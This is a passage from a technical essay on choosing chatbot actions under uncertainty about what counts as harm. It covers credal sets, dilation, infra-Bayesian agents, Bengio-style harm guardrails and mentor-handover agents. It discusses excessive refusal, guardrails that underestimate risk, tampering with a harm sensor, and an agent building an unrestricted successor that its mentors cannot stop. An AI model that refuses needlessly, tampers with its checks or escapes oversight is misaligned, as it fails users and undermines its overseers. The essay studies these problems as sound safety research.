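Both older kinds of record are therefore special cases of credal sets. A set with one member is an ordinary posterior. A set with every possible distribution over the rules contains the same information as a version space, and a lower probability of 1 then means that a statement is true under supervaluation. A common argument for using more than one distribution, mentioned by Chau and colleagues, is that a single probability can't distinguish ignorance from indifference. An exact 0.5 for the stunt means a definite belief that the two verdicts are equally likely, while a range from 0 to 1 means no opinion.

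Like a partial concept, the ranges alone don't record how cases are linked. If the designers judge I and N equally plausible and say nothing else about the weights, the stunt and the post each have a range from 0 to 1, but every member of the set gives the stunt the same probability as the post.

Many authors also require a credal set to be *convex*, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Convexity can add opinions that nobody holds. Suppose one expert gives both the stunt and the post a 1/3 chance of being harmful, another gives both 2/3, and each expert treats the two cases as independent. The average of their distributions gives each case a probability of 1/2, but gives "both are harmful" a probability of 5/18 instead of the 1/4 that independence would give. The two cases are therefore dependent in the averaged distribution, although neither expert treats them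 that way. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) notes that the definition doesn't strictly require convexity. Adding the averages leaves every range of expected values unchanged, so the averages matter mainly when someone reads the members as the views of real people.

### When a range never narrows

The standard way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each member separately and drop any member that gave the new evidence a probability of zero. Suppose raters label the stunt, and each label is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. After one "harmful" label, a member that started with probability p has

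$$p(\text{harmful}\mid\text{label})=\frac{0.9\,p}{0.9\,p+0.1\,(1-p)}$$

A member with p = 0 stays at 0, a member with p = 1 stays at 1, and the members between them still cover everything in between. A range that starts at 0 to 1 therefore never narrows, however many raters agree. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. It disappears if the designers require even a tiny minimum weight for each rule:

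| Minimum weight per rule | Starting range for the stunt | After one "harmful" label | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.0005 | 0.001 to 0.999 | 0.009 to 0.9999 | at least 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.69 to 0.97 | at least 0.9999 |

Walley was not troubled by inertia, because he thought that total ignorance was a trivial model with little practical use and that nearly ignorant sets could still lead to reasonable conclusions. The philosopher Susanna Rinard went further, arguing that total ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal to drop members of the set that gave the evidence an extremely low probability. If the system drops every member that gave the five "harmful" labels less than 1% of the probability that the best member gave them, a range from 0 to 1 shrinks to one from 0.998 to 1.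 Someone has to choose the 1% threshold, which has the same role as ε in a Rashomon set.

These remedies are awkward for anyone who adopted credal sets to follow the evidence alone. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, examines the view that a credal set should contain every distribution compatible with the evidence. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* notes that ways of escaping inertia seem to conflict with that view. Nothing in the feedback on the ladder and the recipe favours a minimum weight of 0.1 over one of 0.0005. The philosopher Seamus Bradley nevertheless argues that some kinds of imprecise probability do better than exact probabilities on three criteria taken together: coherence, learning from evidence, and insensitivity to how someone describes the problem. The three priors in the weight example show how exact probabilities can fail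 the last criterion.

As with a single prior, more labels on ladders and recipes wouldn't change the range for the stunt in any row of the table.

### Dilation

New evidence can also widen a range. With a minimum weight of 0.1, the range for the post starts at 0.2 to 0.8. If a completely reliable rater labels the stunt harmful, only I and I-or-N remain. The post is harmful only under I-or-N, whose share of the remaining weight is between 0.1/0.8 and 0.7/0.8, so the range for the post becomes 0.125 to 0.875. If the rater labels the stunt harmless instead, N and I-and-N remain, and the same calculation gives the same range. This widening, which happens whichever label the rater gives, is called *dilation*.

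The range can widen much more than this. Suppose the designers are sure that the stunt and the post each have a probability of exactly 0.5 of being harmful, but have no idea how the two are related. Let t be the probability that both are harmful. Then I-or-N and I-and-N each have weight t, I and N each have weight 0.5 − t, and t can be anything from 0 to 0.5. After the label "harmful" on the stunt, the probability that the post is harmful is t/0.5 = 2t. After "harmless", it is 1 − 2t. With either label, the probability that the post is harmful changes from exactly 0.5 to a range from 0 to 1. Pedersen and Wheeler's *Demystifying Dilation* works through the same structure with two tosses of a fair coin, where the second toss may depend on the first in some unknown way.

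Critics consider this absurd. The philosopher Roger White argued that someone who knows that their range will be 0 to 1 whatever they learn should have that range already. But for each member of the set, the probabilities after the two possible labels average to the original 0.5, because 0.5 × 2t + 0.5 × (1 − 2t) = 0.5. The two labels also lead to different credal sets, even though both ranges run from 0 to 1. A member with t = 0.4 gives the post a probability of 0.8 after "harmful" and 0.2 after "harmless", so the label on the stunt would prove informative if the designers later learned that t is 0.4.

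Pedersen and Wheeler add that dilation happens only if the set allows for some dependence between the two events. If the designers knew that the stunt and the post were independent, t would be 0.25 and the label on the stunt would leave the post's probability at 0.5. Independence prevents dilation, but it also prevents the system from learning anything about posts from labels on stunts. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, defend dilation differently, by showing that similar losses of opinion count as rational under a much wider class of theories than credal sets.

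With exact probabilities, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, but this result can fail when dilation occurs. A system that chose its questions only to narrow the range for the post would avoid asking about the stunt, even though the answer would eliminate two of the four rules.

### What infra-Bayesian agents add

Dilation can make a system abandon a good plan. With the same set, where t is between 0 and 0.5, suppose that helping with the post is worth 2 if it is harmless and −1 if it is harmful, while refusing is worth 0. Before the rater labels the stunt, the plan of always helping has an expected value of 0.5 under every member of the set. After either label, the lower expectation of helping is −1, so a system that goes by the worst case refuses and gets 0 instead of an expected 0.5.

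*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, changes the update to prevent such reversals. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe its basic object, the *a-measure*. It consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, and gives a quantity f the value

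$$a(f)=\lambda\,\mathbb E_\mu[f]+b$$

A credal set is the special case in which λ is 1 and b is 0 for every member. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the update keeps only the part of μ that fits the observation, and adds to b the value that the plan would have had in the possibilities now ruled out. In the example, the two extreme members look like this after the stunt is labelled harmful:

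| Member | Value of helping, stunt harmful | Offset from "stunt harmless" | Total if it helps | Total if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0: half I, half N | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| t = 0.5: half I-and-N, half I-or-N | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The lowest total is 0.5 for helping and −0.5 for refusing, so the system keeps to its plan. A final step rescales all the totals in the same way, which doesn't change their order.

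Aryal and colleagues built the first working agents of this kind, for small problems called *bandits*, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options (arms) and receives a random reward. In one test, the agent knew only that the first arm pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and that these probabilities could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always picked the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Its worst case was better than that of Bayesian agents whose priors put all their weight on one corner of the allowed region. But the researchers acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also pick the second arm.

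In a second, more informative test, one arm gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in risky worlds the better arm occasionally gives a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is better, but doesn't assign probabilities to the world being "safe" or "risky". *Regret* is the reward lost compared with the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

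| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did no better than a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior, but it avoided the disaster that an inaccurate prior caused. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times higher. Its design, which uses weights for one question but not for another, would also suit the harm example. A designer could use weights where people have a settled view that more labels would reveal, and use none for the choice between opposed moral views.

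### Robust bandits

A candidate set or a prior may leave out the intended rule. Credal sets partly avoid this problem because a hypothesis can be true without being complete. For example, "between 20% and 40% of replies in this style cause a complaint" may be correct even if nobody can write down the rule that determines which replies do.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study learning with such hypotheses. Each one assigns a credal set to every arm, and each round has three steps:

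1. The learner picks an arm.
2. An adversary picks any distribution from the credal set that the true hypothesis assigns to this arm.
3. The learner sees a random outcome from that distribution and receives the corresponding reward.

The learner knows the possible hypotheses but not which of them is true. Its regret over T rounds compares its total reward with the best average reward, V\*, that any arm x guarantees under the true hypothesis h\*:

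$$R_T=T\,V^*-\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big],\qquad V^*=\max_x\min_{P\in h^*(x)}\mathbb E_P[r]$$

The comparison is with a guarantee, so a learner with no regret may still earn much less than the actual world would have allowed.

For a linear version of the problem, Kosoy and Pathak give a learner that runs in polynomial time and whose regret grows roughly as √T, where T is the number of rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average regret per round is 0.1 over 100 rounds and 0.01 over 10,000. The arms and outcomes are points in balls, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating an arm to its average outcome. The learner summarises the average outcomes it has seen with an ellipsoid. It picks the arm with the best worst case, giving less weight to outcomes far from the ellipsoid, and plays it until the average outcome strays too far outside. It then enlarges the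 ellipsoid and chooses again. The number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of T.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so no fast algorithm can solve it in general unless a widely believed conjecture is false. One such change is replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all possible weights on a list of rules. Even a learner that already knew the true hypothesis would then have difficulty finding the best arm. Kosoy and Pathak hope that efficient learners for incomplete hypotheses will help with AI alignment, and call their result a small step in that direction. A preference concept for a chatbot is far more complicated than their linear case.

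### Credal language models

Ensembles are a simpler way to build a credal set for a language model. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) train five LoRA adapters on one frozen model. The adapters differ in size, learning rate, random seed, sample of the training data and which parts of the network they adjust. An answer's lower and upper probabilities are the lowest and highest probabilities that the five adapters give it.

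The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lower probability is above the upper probability of every alternative, a rule called *interval dominance*. If no answer qualifies, the system presents every answer the rule hasn't excluded. For a yes/no question, the system commits exactly when every adapter gives the same verdict a probability above one half. With more than two possible answers, the system may not commit even when every adapter finds the same answer most probable. For example, one adapter might give answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.52, 0.45 and 0.03, while another gives them 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. Both prefer A, but the system doesn't commit because A's lower probability, 0.40, is below B's upper probability, 0.45.

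Adapters may word the same open-ended answer differently, so the method lists the likely answers and groups those that every adapter judges equivalent. It adds the probability of unlisted answers to each group's upper probability, so an incomplete search makes the system more cautious.

The researchers tested versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On the multiple-choice science questions of OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge, the systems committed to an answer on 73–91% of questions, and 89–98% of those answers were correct. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, they committed on 31–48%, and more than 90% of those answers were correct. When the researchers replaced the passage with a wrong one, the systems committed on only 4–8%. They were similarly accurate on TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions when given no passage.

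Much of this success comes from the ensemble itself. When each method answered the 80% of CoQA questions that it ranked as most certain, Gemma was right 85.0% of the time using the credal set and 84.5% using the average of the same adapters. The credal set's advantage was about 8 points in some other comparisons, but the average was slightly better for Gemma on TriviaQA with a passage. The credal set also provides a way to decide when to answer without tuning a threshold.

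In another experiment, with 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, Gemma committed on 97% of the harmful prompts and 38% of the harmless ones. Its committed answers to harmful prompts were refusals. Llama and Qwen also committed more often on harmful prompts. Manchingal and colleagues conclude that commitment measures a model's agreement with itself and can't show whether the model should answer a request. Like other ensembles built on one pretrained model, the adapters can also share that model's mistakes and commit to them.

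It is also difficult to check whether reported ranges are honest. A forecaster who reports single probabilities can be paid by a formula that makes it best to report the true belief. Singh and colleagues explain that no fixed formula does this for credal sets, because a forecaster with several distributions may be unable to rank two possible reports. In their solution, the decision-maker tells the forecaster how likely she is to combine the distributions in various ways, such as averaging them or taking the worst case.

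### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* also returns sets of answers, and it guarantees how often they contain the right one. Suppose a designer wants the sets to contain the right label at least 90% of the time, and sets aside 99 labelled cases. She scores how badly each human label fits the model's prediction, and uses the 90th smallest score as a limit. The set for a new case contains every label whose score is within the limit. If the new case is *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely, its true label has at least a 90% chance of being in the set. The guarantee needs no prior and holds even if the model is poor. But exchangeability fails when a system extends a concept to a new kind of case. If the 99 cases are all ladders and recipes and the model has learned rule I, the set for every mocking post contains only "harmless".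 If raters would call those posts harmful, none of these sets contains the right label. A credal set with a minimum weight of 0.1 for each rule would still give each post a probability range from 0.2 to 0.8, although it doesn't guarantee how often such ranges are right.

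## Choosing and asking when the candidates disagree

A credal set may give the stunt a probability of harm between 0.2 and 0.8, but a chatbot that receives the request must still answer, refuse, or first ask someone whether the stunt counts as harmful. The best choice depends on how bad each mistake would be and on how the chatbot combines rules that classify the stunt in opposite ways.

### One request, several decision criteria

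Suppose answering is worth 5 if the stunt is harmless and −20 if it is harmful, while refusing is worth 0 in both cases. Asking subtracts 1 from the payoff. Assume for now that it always produces the right verdict, so the chatbot then answers a harmless request and refuses a harmful one. An option's regret is how far its payoff falls below the best payoff under the same rule.

| Option | Payoff if harmless (N, I-and-N) | Payoff if harmful (I, I-or-N) | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
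|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 5 | −20 | −20 | 20 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Ask first | 4 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The worst-case criterion, or *maximin*, selects refusing, the option whose lowest payoff is highest. *Minimax regret* selects asking, the option whose largest regret is smallest. Neither criterion uses probabilities. If p is the probability that the stunt is harmful, the expected values are 5 − 25p for answering, 0 for refusing and 4 − 5p for asking. Asking has the highest expected value when p is between 0.05 and 0.8. The chatbot should answer below that range and refuse above it.

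When all the members of an ensemble have learned N, the ensemble sets p to 0, so the chatbot answers and gets −20 if the intended rule is I or I-or-N. Switching to maximin or minimax regret doesn't help, because all the members classify the stunt the same way.

*Unanimity* ranks one option above another only if it is at least as good under every rule. It can't rank any pair of options in the table, so the system needs a default. Abstaining protects a version-space learner from wrong verdicts, but a chatbot that abstains has refused as far as the user is concerned, and refusing forgoes 5 if the stunt is harmless.

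Requiring unanimity does settle the choice if the candidates are probability distributions instead of rules. At every p from 0.2 to 0.8, asking is at least as good as both alternatives, and it ties with refusing only at 0.8. The worst-case result also changes. The lowest expected value of asking over this range is 0, the same as refusing, and asking would be the better choice by this criterion if the upper limit on p were any lower.

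Asking isn't the best option under any single rule. If N is right, the chatbot should answer, and if I is right, it should refuse. A method that considers only options that are best under some rule therefore never asks. Such methods include following the most probable rule, following a rule drawn at random, and counting the best option under each rule as a vote.

Minimax regret also has a weakness, since adding an option can change the decision even when that option isn't chosen. Suppose nobody is available to ask, and the chatbot can either refuse or give safety advice, which is worth 3 if the stunt is harmless and −4 if it is harmful. The largest regret is 3 for refusing and 4 for the advice, so the chatbot refuses. Now suppose it can also give the plain answer, which is worth 5 if the stunt is harmless. The largest regret rises to 5 for refusing, stays at 4 for the advice, and is 20 for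 the plain answer, so the chatbot gives the advice.

### A bound on harm from plausible theories

Maximin becomes too cautious if it includes theories that the data have made very implausible. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) looks for a less extreme version. It studies a *guardrail*, a check that rejects an action if its estimated probability of harm exceeds a limit. In the paper, a *theory* predicts both the data and the harm that would follow from an action, so it can include an interpretation of what "harm" means. The paper assumes that one theory is true but that nobody knows which one.

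When several theories fit the data equally well and one of them is right, a guardrail that averages their forecasts can let the others outweigh the one that correctly predicts harm. The highest forecast is a safe upper limit because it can't be lower than the correct theory's. If some theories are more plausible than others, the guardrail can also take their posterior probabilities into account.

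Let h_τ(x) be the probability of harm from action x under theory τ, and let τ\* be the true theory. For independent observations from a fixed source, the guardrail picks the theory τ̃ with the highest product of posterior and harm probability. After enough data, τ\* has the highest posterior, and then

$$P(\tau^*\mid D)\,h_{\tilde\tau}(x)\;\ge\;P(\tilde\tau\mid D)\,h_{\tilde\tau}(x)\;\ge\;P(\tau^*\mid D)\,h_{\tau^*}(x)$$

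The second inequality holds because τ̃ has the highest product. Dividing by P(τ\* | D) shows that τ̃ predicts at least as much harm as the true theory.

This argument needs theories that make different predictions about the data, and the four harm rules make the same predictions about ladders and recipes. When the predictions don't differ, the bound can fail. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 0.1 and gives an action a 0.9 chance of harm, while a rival has a posterior of 0.6 and gives it a 0.2 chance. Multiplying each posterior by its chance of harm gives 0.09 for the true theory and 0.12 for the rival, so the guardrail picks the rival and reports a risk of only 0.2.

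A second bound works even when theories agree on all the data, and it allows the source of the data to change. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a share α of the combined posterior of that theory and all the theories ranked above it. If α is less than δP(τ\*), where P(τ\*) is the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ

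$$h_{\tau^*}(x)\;\le\;\max_{\tau\ \text{kept}}\,h_\tau(x)$$

for every action at every time. The proof has four steps:

1. Let W be 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory. Each observation z multiplies W by m(z)/P\*(z), where m is the average prediction of all the theories and P\* is the prediction of the true one. Since z comes from P\*, this ratio is at most 1 on average, so W doesn't rise on average.
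2. By Ville's inequality, a positive quantity that doesn't rise on average has at most a probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value.
3. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory therefore never falls below δ times its prior.
4. If α is smaller than this floor, the guardrail always keeps the true theory, and the highest forecast is at least as high as the true one.

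If each harm rule has a prior of 0.25 and δ is 0.05, the floor is 0.0125. The guardrail then keeps all four rules and rejects helping with the stunt, because I and I-or-N classify it as harmful. If the designers instead give N a prior of 0.6, I-and-N 0.2 and the other two 0.1 each, and set α to 0.2, the guardrail keeps only N and I-and-N and allows the stunt. Protecting with 95% confidence against the possibility that I is true would require an α below 0.005. Designers can't verify that α is small enough, because they would have to know which rule is true to know its prior, and if that prior is zero, no α is small enough.

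The bound also covers one ambiguity in the meaning of harm. "Harm has occurred" and "a sensor has recorded harm" fit the same data while the sensor works. If the sensor fails, its readings start to favour the second theory. With a small enough α, the guardrail very probably keeps both theories until the first failure. Bengio and colleagues point out that if the first theory counts tampering with the sensor as harm, the system could avoid tampering from the start.

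### The exploding bandit

They tested the guardrails on a simulated bandit problem with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes/no features, and a hidden list of ten 0s and 1s determines which features raise an arm's average reward. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such lists, and the agent learns about the true one from the rewards it receives. The bandit explodes and ends the episode if any reward exceeds a fixed threshold, so seeking high rewards conflicts with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps.

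Over 10,000 episodes, the guardrail rarely rejected an action when α was near 1, and explosions were common. Lowering α to near 0 made it reject almost everything, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged the theories' forecasts. The guardrail based on the first bound was about as conservative as one with a small α, although the experiment violated that bound's assumptions.

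In a separate test, the researchers measured how often the second bound held. For larger α, it held much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly because the guardrail overestimated the risk of fairly safe actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. A guardrail can therefore satisfy the bound most of the time and still underestimate the risk of the actions that matter most.

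With 1,024 equally likely lists and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires α to be below 0.00005, which is well inside the range where the agent can do almost nothing.

### Refusing more as the set grows

Adding a theory can raise the highest forecast of harm but never lower it. Suppose the chatbot also records whether the day is windy, and both labelled requests came on calm days. Of the 64 rules that fit the two labels, 32 classify a request for a recipe on a windy day as harmful, so a chatbot that acts on the highest forecast refuses it. A chatbot that uses minimax regret asks about this request and every other case where the rules disagree, much like the system Soares imagined, which spent a week asking about wind.

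Expected value can avoid both outcomes if the prior gives such rules a low probability. For example, if the rules that forbid recipes on windy days have a total probability of 1%, the chatbot answers without asking. But as with request length, a prior that gives a low probability to rules about wind might also give a low probability to rules about consent.

Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest learning from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, develop this idea for an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor instead of refusing. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. If something unprecedented happens, the agent can't rule out that it will lead to −L for ever, because no past data bear on it. With a probability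 q of this disaster, the agent's best plan is worth at most

$$1-(L+1)\,q$$

When the value of the agent's best plan falls to −1 or below, a mentor chooses the agent's next action. If L is 99, a 2% chance of disaster is enough for the mentor to choose.

Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them. The probability of starting such a turn is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. The expected number of safety handovers is finite however long the agent runs, so the share of steps under mentor control tends to zero. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent still does at least about as well as its best mentor on all but a vanishing share of steps.

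Their safety theorem concerns events that a short computer program can recognise. If the program has K bits and L is at least 2^(K+C), for some fixed constant C, the agent's own policy never causes the event before a mentor does. A chatbot of this kind would not decide to help with a stunt until a mentor has decided to help with one. But each extra bit in the program doubles the required L, and the limit on the number of handovers grows in proportion to L, so protection against complicated events could take a lot of the mentors' time.

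Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that no computer can run the agent exactly and that they have not tested an approximation. The agent also can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may never reach a beneficial outcome that its mentors can't achieve. The safety theorem is useful only if the mentors never cause the harmful event. Finally, the agent might build a successor without these restrictions, and a mentor might be unable to stop it.

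Refusing to answer can also cause harm, for example in an emergency, which makes excessive caution a more serious problem. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a guardrail that withholds an answer if answering would raise the log-odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)), by more than a set amount compared with saying nothing. Suppose that amount is 1 and answering carries a 10% risk of harm. If silence carries a 5% risk, answering raises the log-odds by 0.75, so the system answers. If silence carries a 1% risk, the increase is 2.4, so the system stays silent.

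This guardrail uses the posterior's average forecast, so a minority of theories that predict harm can again be outweighed by the majority. The safety guarantee in the 2026 paper is also relative to the posterior, and does not establish whether the posterior accounts for the relevant dangers.

### Training on the cases with the largest regret

Minimax regret can also guide training. CoinRun's training levels never separated getting the coin from reaching the end. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study what happens when training includes rare *distinguishing* levels, which separate the intended goal from a substitute.

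Ordinary training maximises the average return over the training levels. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, 1% of the training levels are distinguishing, and training gets within 0.01 of the best possible average. An agent that pursues only the substitute goal can meet this standard, since it loses nothing on 99% of the levels and at most 1 on each of the rest. If 90% of the levels after deployment are distinguishing, and the agent can lose more than 0.5 on each, it can lose more than 0.45 on average. The first theorem in the paper generalises this example, showing that the failure is possible but not that training will produce it.

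The second theorem concerns an agent trained against an adversary that chooses the levels with the highest regret. An ideal agent that can see which level it is in has no regret on any level. An agent within 0.01 of this ideal therefore has regret of at most 0.01 on its worst level, and so on any mixture of levels after deployment. An agent that ignored the intended goal would have high regret on the distinguishing levels, so the adversary would keep choosing them.

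The researchers tested this in three simple grid worlds in which a mouse moves through a maze. In the first, the mouse should find cheese that is usually in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" is the substitute goal. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and a mouse with the wrong goal collects more keys than it needs.

In the first and third worlds, the mouse learned the right goal with ordinary training only once about 10% of the levels were distinguishing; in the second, 1% was enough. In the first world, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%. The most advanced method, which edits high-regret levels and calculates regret exactly, was robust in all three worlds even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

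The other regret-based methods failed when the distinguishing levels became too rare, because an adversary can't replay a level it has never encountered. Editing levels helped even when training started with no distinguishing levels, provided the edits could create them.

Regret was also hard to estimate. When the researchers did not calculate it exactly, they compared the agent's latest return on a level with the highest return it had achieved there. In the third world, the distinguishing levels have few chests, so the agent seldom earned a high return by chance and its estimated regret stayed too low. Training that combined this estimate with level editing did worse than ordinary training.

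Abdel Sadek and colleagues also show that maximin training can still produce the wrong goal if some levels offer only low returns. Every agent gets nothing in an impossible maze, so an adversary that selects levels for the lowest return can keep choosing that maze, and the agent learns nothing. Regret in that maze is zero because no agent could have done better.

These experiments assume a reliable reward for the intended goal on levels that distinguish it from other goals. The adversary searches over levels while the goal stays fixed, whereas the payoff table compares different rules on a single request. In the harm example, the method could direct training towards stunts and posts, but someone would still have to decide whether they are harmful.

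### Utilities on different scales

The payoff table uses the same units for every rule. Candidate utility functions often have no common unit, since multiplying one by 10 doesn't change how it ranks the options. Suppose one candidate assigns 5 to answering, another assigns −20, and both assign 0 to refusing. The largest regret is 20 for answering and 5 for refusing, so minimax regret selects refusing. Multiplying the first candidate by 10 raises the largest regret for refusing to 50, so minimax regret selects answering instead. With equal probabilities, the expected value of answering also changes from −7.5 to 15. Unanimity avoids this problem because it only compares options within each utility function.

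One remedy is to rescale each utility function so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1. For the original table, asking then scores 0.8 if the stunt is harmless and 0.95 if it is harmful. Asking now has the highest expected value when p is between 0.17 and 0.94, instead of between 0.05 and 0.8. But after rescaling, an unnecessary refusal counts as much as assisting with harm, although the designers had judged the harm four times as serious.

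Stuart Armstrong has proposed a conservative mixture that doesn't need common units. For two candidate rewards R₁ and R₂, the system maximises

$$R=\log R_1+\log R_2$$

Multiplying R₂ by 1,000 only adds the constant log 1,000, so it doesn't affect the choice. Suppose a system can divide 100 units of effort between making people happy and producing videos of happy people, and one unit is enough for one happy person or 1,000 videos. Maximising R₁ + R₂ would put all 100 units into videos. Maximising the logarithmic mixture would put 50 units into each, however many videos a unit produces. This matches Armstrong's expectation that the mixture would produce many videos but also many happy people.

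The mixture still depends on the zero point. If 100 people are already happy and R₁ counts them, the system puts all 100 units into videos. The logarithm is also undefined for zero and negative rewards, so a designer would have to add constants to the stunt's payoffs and justify them. Unwanted candidates also take resources from the intended one. If ten candidates each need separate effort, the intended one gets a tenth of the resources.

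A mixture works best when one course of action can serve several goals, as when an agent in CoinRun collects the coin on its way to the end of the level. It works less well for a chatbot deciding whether to help with the stunt, because the chatbot can't both help and refuse.

### Asking questions that people can answer

The payoff table counts the full burden of a question against a single request. If 1,000 similar requests will follow and one answer settles them all, asking is worthwhile whenever p is between 0.00005 and 0.9998. It therefore often makes sense for a chatbot's developers to settle a category of requests once, even if interrupting each user would be a nuisance.

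A common way to choose among possible questions is to pick the one with the highest *information gain*, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the rule or reward. If the four harm rules are equally likely, a label on the stunt or the post gives 1 bit, and another label on the ladder gives 0.

A robot that uses Merker and colleagues' three-part prior and chooses its questions by information gain tends to ask about the features that the teacher neglected. Averaged over 20 simulated configurations, this prior beat the standard one by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The robot can also tell the person which neglected feature to focus on when comparing two movements.

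They tested both ideas with 12 people, who answered ten questions about each of two versions of the coffee task. The new prior and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and each helped more when combined with the other. Participants also found the questions easier with explanations. However, the researchers told participants which objectives to pursue and gave the system the correct list of neglected features. The study therefore shows that people can convey a known preference through such questions, but not whether the system can find the right features to ask about. If the system wrongly treats a well-taught feature as neglected, it discards what the person already taught it.

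Focusing on one feature can also leave its weight relative to the others unclear. One participant was unsure how much weight to give it. In simulations with a single neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but performance declined as the number of questions grew. Answers about distance from a person, for example, don't show how to trade that distance against keeping the mug away from a laptop. Similarly, a rater judging the stunt may be able to say that injury is bad and that consent matters without knowing how to weigh one against the other.

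A useful question also has to make the alternatives clear. According to Arbital, a person looking at the tank photographs might describe the possible categories and ask which one the user meant, or produce new pictures that would distinguish them. This works for tanks and weather, but it is much harder when two candidates differ over an abstract concept that the system can't express in a picture or a short description.

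People also make mistakes. If their answers about the stunt are right 90% of the time and the chatbot always follows them, asking has an expected value of 3.5 when the stunt is harmless and −3 when it is harmful. The largest regret of asking rises from 1 to 3, and the range of p where asking has the highest expected value narrows to 0.08–0.54. At 80% accuracy, the largest regret is 5, the same as for refusing.

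These calculations assume that there is a correct verdict on the stunt and that the person is trying to report it. If people disagree about the stunt, a chatbot that follows whoever it asks would treat the same request differently depending on who was available.
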